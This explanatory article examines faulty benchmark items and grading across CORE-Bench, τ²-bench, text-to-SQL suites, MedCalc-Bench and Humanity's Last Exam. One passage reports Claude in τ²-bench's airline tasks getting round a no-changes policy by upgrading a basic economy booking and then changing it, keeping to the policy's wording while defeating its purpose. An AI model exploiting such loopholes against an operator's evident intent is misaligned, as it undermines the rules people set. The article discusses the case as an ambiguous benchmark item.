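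Several of the errors came from how the makers allowed for small variations. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the spread of those results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The makers did not notice these problems when the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were real at that point.

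*CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's leaderboard, confirms the scores as 77.78% and 95.5%. Scores there move in steps of 2.22 points, which implies 45 tasks, so the agent first passed 35 and failed 10. Accepting eight more answers and removing one failed task would give 43 passes out of 44 (97.7%), but the published 95.5% corresponds to 42 out of 44. The figures fit if the agent had originally passed the removed task, or if one of the eight answers had already counted as correct.

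The leaderboard shows a manually corrected score only for this agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place, still has its automatic score of 62.2%. Some of its failures may be on the same eight tasks, so the 33-point gap between the two agents probably overstates the difference.

In the last example, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the model failed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from τ²-bench, where an AI agent plays a customer service worker. In the airline section, company policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the agent is supposed to refuse such requests. But the policy also allowed customers to upgrade to a higher cabin class, where bookings could be changed, so Claude upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

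Anthropic acknowledges that Claude followed the wording of the policy but defeated its apparent purpose. A reviewer who cares about the customer might call the verdict a false flag, while one who works for the airline might confirm the failure. "Defective item" is probably the best category. When Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any route to a change, Claude stopped using the loophole, which suggests the original wording was the problem.

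Anthropic corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks and sent the changes to the benchmark's makers. It then tested three of its models on both versions.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

A footnote in the same document gives the first score as 67.9%, without explaining the difference. On either figure, Opus 4.5 was about level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and 10 points ahead on the corrected ones. Anthropic does not report how much of each gain came from the loopholes and how much from the other corrections. The company stood to benefit from a higher score for its new model, but it advised against using the airline section to compare models.

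## Database queries rejected by a stricter test

Text-to-SQL systems translate a question such as "How many students own a cat?" into a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and return the result. A wrong query often returns an ordinary-looking table, so some systems decline to answer when confidence is low, and come with a promise that wrong answers will be rare. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that promise depends on how a benchmark marks answers. The team, which is not the one that audited the production SQL judge, then had an AI, and later human experts, examine the verdicts.

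### One database or many

The usual test runs the system's query and the reference query on one database and passes the system's query if both return the same result. A question can have many correct queries, so comparing results is fairer than comparing text. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. For example, if the question is about the weight of the youngest dog, a query for the weight of the youngest pet of any kind will pass if the youngest pet in the database is a dog.

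Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) proposed a stricter test in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. They generate many random databases, keep a small set that exercises as much of the reference query as possible, and pass an answer only if it matches the reference on every database in that set. Liu and colleagues applied this test to Spider-Realistic, a benchmark of 508 questions about 19 databases, adding between 24 and 59 artificial databases to each original. An answer must still match on the original, so the stricter test can only add flags.

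In a pilot on a related set of questions, the team made small edits to reference queries, such as reversing a comparison. Of the 832 edits that changed the result on at least one test database, testing on the original database alone missed 7.0%. The stricter test therefore detects real differences between queries, but it doesn't show which query is wrong. If the reference is wrong, the stricter test will reject more correct answers.

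### A promise of at most 10% wrong answers

The system in the study writes 50 queries for each question and groups those that return the same results. Its confidence is the largest group's share of the usable queries. If all 50 are usable and 40 return the same results, the confidence is 0.8. The system answers with a query from the largest group, but only when its confidence reaches a cutoff.

Half of the questions, already marked right or wrong by the test, are used to set the cutoff. The method, called conformal risk control, picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies

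n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10

where n is the number of these questions and R is the share that the system would answer wrongly. With 254 questions, the rule allows 24 wrong answers. If new questions come from the same source, the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to one of them is then at most 10% on average.

The promised 10% limit on wrong answers is a share of all questions, and declining to answer never counts as wrong. A system that answers 100 of 200 questions and gets 20 wrong stays within the limit, even though a fifth of its answers are wrong. The limit also covers only answers that fail the test.

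Liu and colleagues used the single database to set the cutoff for four models specialised in SQL, then marked the same answers with both tests. They had preregistered this comparison. The table gives wrong answers as a share of the held-out test questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Single database | Stricter test | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.81% | 20.04% | 10.23 |
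| Kwai-14B | 9.97% | 18.05% | 8.08 |
| Omni-32B | 9.48% | 18.99% | 9.51 |
| XiYan-32B | 9.84% | 12.95% | 3.11 |

When the team instead tested the models on databases not used to set the cutoff, the smallest rise was 2.73 points, so the full range is 2.7 to 10.2 points. The stricter test can only add flags, so the direction of the change was guaranteed, but its size was not. Using the stricter test throughout brought the measured risk back to about 10%, mostly because the models declined more questions. The share of questions declined rose by 14 to 17 percentage points for three of the models and by 5 for XiYan-32B.

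Other stricter tests have similar effects. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) generates test databases from the questions instead of the reference queries, and measured performance fell by 3–14% across ten models. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which two queries give different results. On BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, this lowered the accuracy of ten systems by 10 to 14 points, and the top system fell to fourth place.

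Klopfenstein and colleagues also inspected 50 of the top system's newly rejected queries. The most common cause was a faulty reference query. The system was wrong in 26% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the ordinary test and failed the stricter one. The reference was at fault in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2. Unanimous disagreement with a reference query was a good sign that the reference needed checking.

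### What the stricter test rejected

Liu and colleagues had an AI label every rejected answer in two overlapping groups. The first contains the 521 answers that passed on the single database but failed the stricter test. The second contains all 2,779 answers that failed the stricter test, from both the ordinary system and the version that used the stricter test throughout. Many of these had also failed on the single database. The same answer often recurs across models and runs, so the 2,779 answers represent only 742 distinct cases.

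| AI's label | Meaning | Failed only the stricter test | All rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic error | The system answered the question wrongly | 136 (26.1%) | 972 (35.0%) |
| Underspecified question | The question permits both queries | 195 (37.4%) | 723 (26.0%) |
| Suspected faulty reference query | The reference fits the question less well than the system's query | 107 (20.5%) | 887 (31.9%) |
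| Defect in a synthetic database | The queries differ only on unrealistic data | 83 (15.9%) | 161 (5.8%) |
| Comparison artefact | The results contain the same information, but the software called them different | 0 | 36 (1.3%) |

In the terms used for the other audits, only the first row contains failures. The next three rows contain mostly defective items, and the last contains false flags.

Some of the faulty reference queries are easy to confirm by running them. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and finds no match, while the system's query returns the number. Another question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, which sorts "9" above "30", so the reference query returns the wrong car. A third asks for the dogs whose owners spent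 more than 1,000 on treatment, but the reference query returns every dog except those.

The less obvious labels depend on the accuracy of the AI that assigned them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. It labelled the cases in two separate passes, with the cases regrouped and the list of labels reversed the second time, and a third session settled disagreements. The two passes chose the same label for 85.0% of distinct cases in the first population and 89.5% in the second. These figures measure only consistency, because the same model made both passes. In the first population, 68.8% of the cases were marked as borderline in at least one pass.

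### A blinded check with a control group

The AI had suspected a faulty reference query in 73 of the 508 questions. Two database engineers checked all 73, plus two random control groups of 40. One control group came from the 130 questions where the AI had examined rejected answers but had not suspected the reference query. The other came from the 305 questions where the stricter test had rejected no answers.

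The engineers worked independently and saw only the question, the database structure and the reference query, which they had to run. The questions were in random order, and the engineers were not told which group each belonged to. The team set the decision rule before labelling began. The AI's flag would count as supported if the defect rate among flagged questions was at least 40% and at least 25 percentage points higher than in the first control group. If the difference was below 10 points, the flag would count as refuted and the team would withdraw its claims about faulty references.

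| Group | Questions checked | Faulty references | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 73 | 40 | 54.8% |
| Examined by the AI, not flagged | 40 | 8 | 20.0% |
| No rejected answers | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The difference of 34.8 points meets the rule. Without the control group, the 54.8% could mean that the engineers were strict enough to fault about half of any set of queries.

The flags are still a rough guide. The engineers rejected 33 of the 73, 15 of them because they considered the question underspecified. They confirmed 31 of the 34 flags on which both AI passes had agreed without expressing uncertainty, but only 9 of the other 39. An auditor with little time could accept the flags with confident agreement and have people read the rest.

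The AI also missed many faulty references. Applying each group's rate to all the questions in that group gives

(40 + 0.200 × 130 + 0.075 × 305) / 508 = 17.5%

or about 89 faulty references in the benchmark, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. The preregistration did not include this estimate. More than half of the 89 are on questions the AI did not flag, so correcting only the flagged ones would leave most of the faults in place. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* found a similar weakness in another AI reviewer: *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that 90.6% of the errors its reviewer identified were real, but that it found only 24.5% of all errors.

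The engineers agreed on whether a reference was faulty for 94.1% of the questions (kappa 0.86). The project lead settled the disagreements, which could have introduced bias, but each engineer's verdicts alone also satisfy the rule, with differences of 36.2 and 27.7 points. Both engineers belonged to the research team's laboratory and knew the hypothesis, which is a more serious concern. Their instructions also gave examples of the kinds of defect the AI had found, which may have made the engineers more likely to see those defects. They tested only one of the five labels, so the claim that 26% to 35% of rejected answers were semantic errors still rests on the AI's judgment.

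### Relabelling only the rejected answers reverses the gap

The labels can be used to recalculate the gap between the system's reported and actual risk. The gap below is the risk under each set of verdicts minus the risk reported with the single database, in percentage points. A positive gap means the system makes more errors than reported.

| Verdicts used | Kwai-32B | Kwai-14B | Omni-32B | XiYan-32B |
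|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter test, unchanged | +10.23 | +8.08 | +9.50 | +3.11 |
| Answers that failed only the stricter test relabelled | +2.26 | +2.37 | +2.54 | +1.00 |
| All rejected answers relabelled | −4.99 | −3.37 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

(Omni-32B's first figure differs slightly from the earlier table because the two calculations break ties differently.)

In the last two rows, a rejected answer counts as wrong only if the AI labeled it a semantic error. The second row can't fall below zero because it keeps the verdict on every answer that the single database rejected. The third row also no longer counts some answers that both tests rejected. Those answers were part of the reported risk of about 10%, so leaving them out makes the system look safer than reported. Kwai-32B's risk, for example, falls from the reported 9.81% to 4.82%.

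The AI had examined no answers that passed, so relabelling could only remove failures, as in the deduplication study's audit of flags. As a stress test, Liu and colleagues also assumed that all 259 passed answers to the 73 questions with suspect references were wrong. The gap became positive again for XiYan-32B, at +3.20 points, but stayed negative for the other three models. This assumption was extreme, and settling the matter required someone to read the answers that had passed.

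### Expert verdicts on both sides

Two other SQL experts judged all 1,028 distinct answers that XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B gave in one run. They had to run each query, and they did not see the reference query or the result of either test. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases (kappa 0.94).

| Source of the verdicts | Risk for XiYan-32B | Risk for Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database | 9.89% | 9.84% |
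| Stricter test | 12.96% | 20.25% |
| Experts | 19.99% | 17.21% |

The experts judged that a system meant to give at most 10% wrong answers gave 20.0% with one model and 17.2% with the other. The stricter test underestimated the error rate by 7 percentage points for XiYan-32B and overestimated it by 3 for Kwai-32B, so an evaluator can't treat its result as an upper limit on the error rate.

The experts judged only about 37% of the answers that the stricter test rejected to be wrong, close to the AI's 35%. They also judged 17.7% of XiYan-32B's passed answers and 15.1% of Kwai-32B's to be wrong. Far more answers passed than were rejected, so the passed answers contained most of the errors (72 of 93 for XiYan-32B and 53 of 94 for Kwai-32B).

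A passed answer matches the reference query on every test database, so if the answer is wrong, the reference is probably wrong in the same way. Given the earlier estimate of about 89 faulty references, it is plausible for 72 wrong answers to have passed. The two pairs of experts judged different things, but their findings support each other.

The experts could not give a usable verdict on some questions, usually because the question was underspecified. Liu and colleagues tried three rules for these cases: they used the stricter test's verdict, used the single database's verdict, or dropped the question. They combined each rule with three sets of expert verdicts (those on which both experts agreed, the first expert's alone, and the second expert's alone), giving nine conventions.

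| Convention | Expert verdicts | Questions without a usable verdict | Gap for XiYan-32B | Gap for Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agree | Stricter test decides | +10.10 | +7.37 |
| 2 | Both agree | Single database decides | +9.25 | +6.19 |
| 3 | Both agree | Dropped | +10.14 | +6.79 |
| 4, 5, 6 | First expert | The same three rules | +9.41 to +11.93 | +6.42 to +7.94 |
| 7, 8, 9 | Second expert | The same three rules | +9.41 to +11.93 | +6.42 to +7.94 |

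The paper gives one range for each model across the six conventions that use a single expert, so the last two rows show the same range. The gap is positive under all nine conventions. Excusing rejected answers had made it negative, and adding verdicts on passed answers made it positive again. The choice among the nine conventions changes the gap by less than 3 points, far less than the decision to read passed answers does.

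All nine results use the same two people's verdicts on the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations. They cover two of the four models and one of the three runs. The team preregistered this expert audit for a different question and calculated these gaps afterwards.

That other question was whether a system's confidence score looks better when the same test both produces the score and marks the answers. Scores were judged by the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. When the stricter test marked the answers, using its databases to group the 50 queries raised this probability by 8.3 points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 points for Kwai-32B. When experts marked them, the gain was 7.0 points for Kwai-32B but only 1.5 points for XiYan-32B, which could be due to chance. Developers who compare confidence scores therefore need verdicts from a source that did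 not help produce the scores.

### Corrected annotations and leaderboard positions

Faulty references also affect which system appears to be best. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks each item by running its own queries, and human experts verified every problem it reported. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark. In one BIRD item, the annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 through 12, although it includes kindergarten.

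The experts confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports on BIRD. Another 35 errors came from an earlier audit and from searches for similar mistakes. The experts did not check every item that the agent had passed, so there may be more errors.

The team then drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Twelve systems did better on the corrected version and four did worse. The table shows six of the 16, with ranks in brackets. The last column gives results with only the reference queries corrected and any faulty questions and background information left as they were.

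| System | Original items | All errors corrected | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) | 69% (13th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) | 71% (7th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) | 75% (3rd) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 81% (1st) | 75% (3rd) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (1st) | 80% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) | 70% (10th) |

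A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original items had a correlation of 0.85 with the leaderboard for the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected items. With 100 items, though, small differences in score can move a system many places. On the original items, only six correct answers separated 7th place from 15th.

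The rankings also depend on what is corrected. GSR ranks 13th if everything is corrected and 3rd if only the reference queries are. CHESS ranks first either way, which makes its rise more convincing. It gained 26 items after full correction. On 12 of those, the team had changed only the reference query. CHESS's original answer already matched the new reference on 11 of them, so those 11 earlier failures were false flags. On the other 14, the question or background information had changed too, and clearer instructions may explain some of the gains.

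Auditors disagree about how many items are faulty. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, manually reviewed 200 random items from nearly the same BIRD development set and found errors in 68 (34%). Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of their 100 items. If both teams had applied the same standard, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so one team was probably stricter.

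BIRD's maintainers released a revised version in November 2025, but it left 47 of the 68 errors unchanged. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the revised items are still faulty. They calculate that, with this many errors, the top system on the development set cannot be reliably distinguished from the next 20. The true number may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that each correction could shift the gap between two systems by the maximum possible amount.

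## A medical calculation benchmark with corrected answers

In medicine, correcting a faulty reference answer usually requires a doctor to work out the right one. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) saved doctors' time by having a language model recompute a benchmark's answers and asking physicians to check only a sample of the disputed ones.

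In the MedCalc-Bench benchmark, a model reads a patient note from a published case report and calculates a clinical score, such as the patient's risk of stroke. The benchmark covers 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that many US doctors use, and has 1,047 test items. Results from a formula pass if they are within 5% of the reference answer, while dates and points-based scores have to match exactly. To produce the reference answers, the makers used GPT-4 to extract the relevant values from each note and Python scripts to combine them into a score.

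### Five copies of one auditor

Ye and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the note, the question, the reference answer and the values it was calculated from, and asked whether the answer was correct. They ran five copies of this auditor and flagged an item if at least four rejected the answer. This flagged 279 items (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. The team inspected flagged items and found three kinds of error.

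The first is wrong extraction. One item asks for the anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. GPT-4 apparently mistook the patient's hemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, which can't reach that level. The uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is high and fits the patient's severe acidosis. The usual correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin), so using 17.1 for albumin gives the reference answer of −2.75.

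Other answers are wrong because of errors in the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one component twice and inflated the score.

Some questions have no valid answer. One requires correcting a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The script still applied the formula and changed the sodium from 141 to 139.4. The albumin item also has no valid answer because the note doesn't include an albumin level, so better extraction would not produce one.

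A physician on the team reviewed seven flagged items from their own specialty and agreed with the auditor on all seven. This is weak support because the physician chose the items and read the auditor's critique before deciding.

### New answers and a blind check

The team then had an agent based on Google's Gemini answer each question, with web search and a tool for running code. The agent saw only the note and the question, so the original answer could not influence it. It ran five times per item, and the team accepted an answer only if a supermajority of runs agreed. Three matching answers were enough if a fourth was close.

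| Result of recomputing | Test items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New answer within 5% of the original | 601 | 57.4% |
| New answer differs by more than 5% | 220 | 21.0% |
| Question unanswerable | 66 | 6.3% |
| No supermajority, so no new answer | 160 | 15.3% |

The two middle rows contain 286 items, or 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues treat the closeness of this figure to the auditor's 26.6% as a sanity check, but the totals could be similar even if the two stages flagged partly different items.

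Three physicians recomputed 50 of the 286 disputed items, one physician per item, without seeing the original or the new answer. Their results agreed with the new answer on 37 items (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%), so at least three matched neither. On items with numerical answers, the original answers differed from the physician's result by an average of 72.7%, and the new ones by 20.1%.

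If those 50 are typical of the disputed items, the original answer was wrong on about 229 of the 286, or 22% of the test set. The 27.3% figure is higher because it counts every disagreement as an error in the original answer. The true share could exceed 22%, because no physician checked the 601 items on which the two answers agreed or the 160 without a new answer. Checking a control group of undisputed items, as the SQL study did, would have shown how often Gemini repeated GPT-4's mistakes.

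In their comments, the physicians also identified items that a new answer can't repair. Many notes cover weeks or months of treatment, but the question doesn't specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on which guideline is used. For example, 80 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under an older US guideline, which uses a conversion factor of 12, but 376 mg under the current one, which uses 4.7. Some states still appear to follow the older guideline. Repairing these items requires adding the missing date or guideline to the question, just as the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro added unstated requirements.

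Ye and colleagues replaced the reference answers on the 50 reviewed items with the physicians' results. Where the agent had made a systematic mistake, they also revised similar items that no physician had seen. They published the answers from before and after this step, so other researchers can see what the review changed.

### Abstaining as the right answer

Another research group had removed about 10% of the test items and left the remaining answers unchanged. Ye and colleagues kept the unanswerable items and changed their reference answer to "N/A", so a model passes such an item by declining to give a number. They argue that a system used in a hospital should refer these cases to a person, and that a benchmark should reward this.

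Results from another medical benchmark suggest that models need this test. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review the records of 750 patient cases and return a verdict on each. According to the leaderboard from Scale Labs, which published the benchmark, all sixteen systems gave firm verdicts too often, doing so in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases where the record called for deferring. Their rates of unnecessary abstention were lower, at 7.3% to 16.5%.

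Abstaining is the correct answer for 66 of the 887 items with new answers, so a model that never abstains can score at most 92.6%, and one that always abstains scores 7.4%. If the evaluator deletes the 66 items, never abstaining doesn't lower a model's score.

But the instructions have to match the scoring. The prompt in the team's training experiment tells the model to answer "unknown" only when key information is clearly missing. In the sodium item, nothing is missing, but the formula doesn't apply. A model that follows the prompt literally has reason to calculate 139.4 and would then be marked wrong.

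### Correction compared with exclusion

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which ten are defective. Seven have a wrong reference answer that an auditor can correct, and three are unanswerable. Two models each fail 18 of the 90 sound items and match none of the original reference answers on the ten defective ones. Both match five of the seven corrected answers. On the three unanswerable items, Model A gives a number and Model B abstains.

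| Rule | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original answers | 28 of 100 (28%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| Exclude the ten items | 18 of 90 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Correct the ten items | 23 of 100 (23%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Model B's better handling of unanswerable questions shows up only if the faulty items are corrected rather than excluded. Correction also preserves the benchmark's coverage, because MedCalc-Bench has only about 19 test items per calculator and a faulty script can invalidate most of them at once. Excluding those items could remove a whole calculator from the test.

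But correction demands more of the auditor, who has to supply the right answer as well as show that the old one is unreliable. The physicians disagreed with about a quarter of the new answers they checked. At that rate, two or three of the ten corrections in the example would be wrong, which could shift a model's failure rate by up to 3 points, the gap between A and B. A cautious evaluator could correct only the items whose new answers a person has confirmed and exclude the other defective items.

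Ye and colleagues used exclusion as well, since they scored models only on the 887 items with new answers.

### Effects on scores and on training

In February 2026 the team tested four leading models with web search and code execution on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new answers.

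The original answers agree with the new ones on 601 of the 887 items, so a model that gave every new answer exactly would have scored only about 68% under the old grading. Developers comparing strong models would mostly have been measuring how often each model reproduced errors in the original answers.

Scores also depend on which version of the benchmark a developer uses. The makers began releasing revisions in November 2025. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a revised one. Corrected answers explain only part of that gap, because the makers had replaced about 70% of the test items. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model without naming the version. Ye and colleagues infer that Anthropic used the original.

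Developers also train models on benchmark answers, so the team tested whether the errors harm training. It trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and makes similar responses more likely. Both copies were trained on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings, but one was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones.

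On the 50 items that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the new answers scored 51.9% and the other 38.4%. Both had started at 28%. The paper's 95% interval for the better copy, 50.5% to 53.3%, is far too narrow for a test of 50 items and appears to cover only the variation between versions of the model saved late in training. The 13.5-point difference is about seven items, all from the set where the original and new answers disagreed.

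On the 887 items, the two copies scored 71.4% and 62.6%. This comparison is larger but partly circular, because the same method produced the answers used to train the higher-scoring copy and most of the answers used to grade it. On three other medical test sets, including two revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage was only about 1 point. The new answers are probably better for training, but the benefit outside this benchmark looks small.

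### Answers written with a model's help

The original reference answers contained GPT-4's mistakes, and the new ones may contain Gemini's. If Gemini misreads a scoring rule, all five runs can agree on a wrong answer. A related model that misreads the rule in the same way then gets credit, while a more accurate model is marked wrong.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can't catch such errors. Their main safeguard, the physicians' blind check, covered only 50 items. If 26% of the other 236 changed answers are also wrong, about 61 errors remain, or 7% of the 887 items. Because of these errors, a model that shared all of Gemini's habits could score up to 7 points higher than one that answered as the physicians would. The later revisions to unreviewed items should have reduced that advantage, but any mistakes Gemini shares with GPT-4 would increase it.

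Leaving out the 160 items without a supermajority may also help Gemini models, because Gemini's runs disagreed on those items. The cleanest test for favouritism would compare models only on items that physicians answered. With 50 items, though, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 points either way, so the team would need several hundred items to detect an advantage of 7 points.

The makers' corrected release, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has faults too. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed the code for all 55 calculators and reports more than 20 errors, some of which affected reference answers. In one script, a field name misspelled as "liver_diease" removed the points for liver disease from every affected patient's score. Some of the other corrections are debatable. For example, replacing a liver formula with a newer version changes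 the question.

Krohn-Grimberghe also examined 58 items that GPT-5.2-Thinking failed even with the calculator's rules in its prompt. The audit attributed 29 failures to the model and 19 to the benchmark, and classed 10 as ambiguous. These verdicts drew partly on the model's assessment of its own answers. Counting the 19 benchmark errors and the 10 ambiguous items as passes raises the estimated accuracy from 94.7% to 97.4%. Both figures assume that GPT-5.2-Thinking would pass every item that a weaker model had passed.

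Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, cite both audits as their reason for avoiding the original version of the benchmark. They report 86.7% accuracy on the 1,100 test items of a later Verified version. They attribute all 146 failures to their own system, 80 to misread notes and 66 to faulty calculator code. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also sorted failures by the model's mistake and had no category for a wrong reference answer.

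At least one of the 146 is worth rechecking. The item asks for the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem, for a 47-year-old man with diabetes who takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The reference answer is 5, which counts the drug as evidence of high cholesterol. The system answered 4 because it did not count the drug. Doctors often prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so a physician could reasonably defend either score.

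## Exam questions that reviewers could not settle

One debatable item, like the HEART score, has little effect on a benchmark's failure rate, but Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has hundreds. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam and could not settle 689 questions (27.6%).

### How wrong answers passed the entry test

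The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI built the exam from questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, and 18% are on biology, medicine or chemistry. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

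The exam's makers first put each question to several leading models and accepted a short-answer question only if every model failed. This removes easy questions but also admits some with a wrong reference answer, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer that no model matched, those 2,100 questions would make up about 16% of the 13,000.

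The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions, but could skip fully verifying a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After releasing the exam, its makers offered a bounty for error reports and checked each report by hand.

### Why two reviews found different error rates

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published literature. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

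The makers had audited samples from the whole exam before its release. They replied to FutureHouse with a second review, which covered biology, chemistry and health questions.

| Review | Reviewers | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, whole exam | Students from top US universities, who solved the questions in full | Auditors, organisers and the question's author agreed after discussion | 15.4% |
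| Makers, biology, chemistry and health | Several experts per question, with a reply from its author | The experts' objections stood after review | About 18% |
| The same review, counted differently | The same experts | One expert objected | 25% |
| FutureHouse, biology and chemistry | Human reviewers with AI analysis | Published literature contradicted the answer or showed it to be misleading | About 29% |

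The table accounts for most of the gap between 15.4% and 29%. Limiting the count to the biology, chemistry and health questions adds about 3 points. Including every question that one expert objected to adds 7 more. The remaining 4 points could come from FutureHouse's reliance on published literature, from its inclusion of misleading answers, or from chance.

The 15.4% is a rough estimate. The published paper says each audit covered 200 questions, while Phan and colleagues say 300, and 15.4% of either number is not a whole number of questions. The 95% interval is about 11% to 21% for a sample of 200 and 12% to 20% for a sample of 300.

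The exam's makers argue that one objection is not enough to show that a question is flawed. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Counting every objection also inflates the error rate as reviewers are added. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 3% of sound questions, 8.7% of sound questions will draw at least one objection, but only 0.3% will draw objections from a majority.

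But a lone objector may also be the only reviewer who knows of a paper that refutes the answer, so counting votes can't settle the matter. The questions that make up the 7-point gap between 18% and 25% are best treated as a separate, disputed group. The exam has about 450 questions in biology, medicine and chemistry, so this group would contain roughly 30.

The makers give two other reasons for caution. First, some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't check in the literature. This is a fair objection to calling those answers wrong, but it conflicts with the makers' promise that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer supported only by its author's unpublished work is uncertain for everyone else. Second, the makers say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a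 source that proved the answer. This defence can't apply to the three quarters of the exam that isn't multiple-choice.

Question writers had an interest in defending their questions, since they could win money and co-authorship of the paper. They also knew the subject best, so a sensible procedure would consider their replies but let someone else decide. The exam's makers instead continued the discussion until everyone agreed, which left no category for questions on which informed people still disagreed.

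### Verified, revised and uncertain

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and its answer were correct, because they considered admitting a faulty question worse than excluding a sound one. The makers' audit, by contrast, treated a question as sound unless the participants agreed that it was faulty.

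| Group | Meaning | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Correct as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | Corrected and checked again | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | Not settled with the available expertise and evidence | 689 | 27.6% |

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times. If the models' answers consistently differed from the reference answer, the team could send the question back to experts, but it did not treat agreement among models as proof. Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision.

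The second stage covered faulty questions that the team could repair without changing what they tested. Two independent teams of experts, most with master's degrees or doctorates, proposed corrections, and internal experts chose or combined them. Some corrections were straightforward. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and its reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation. The nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain, so the team changed the answer to the midbrain.

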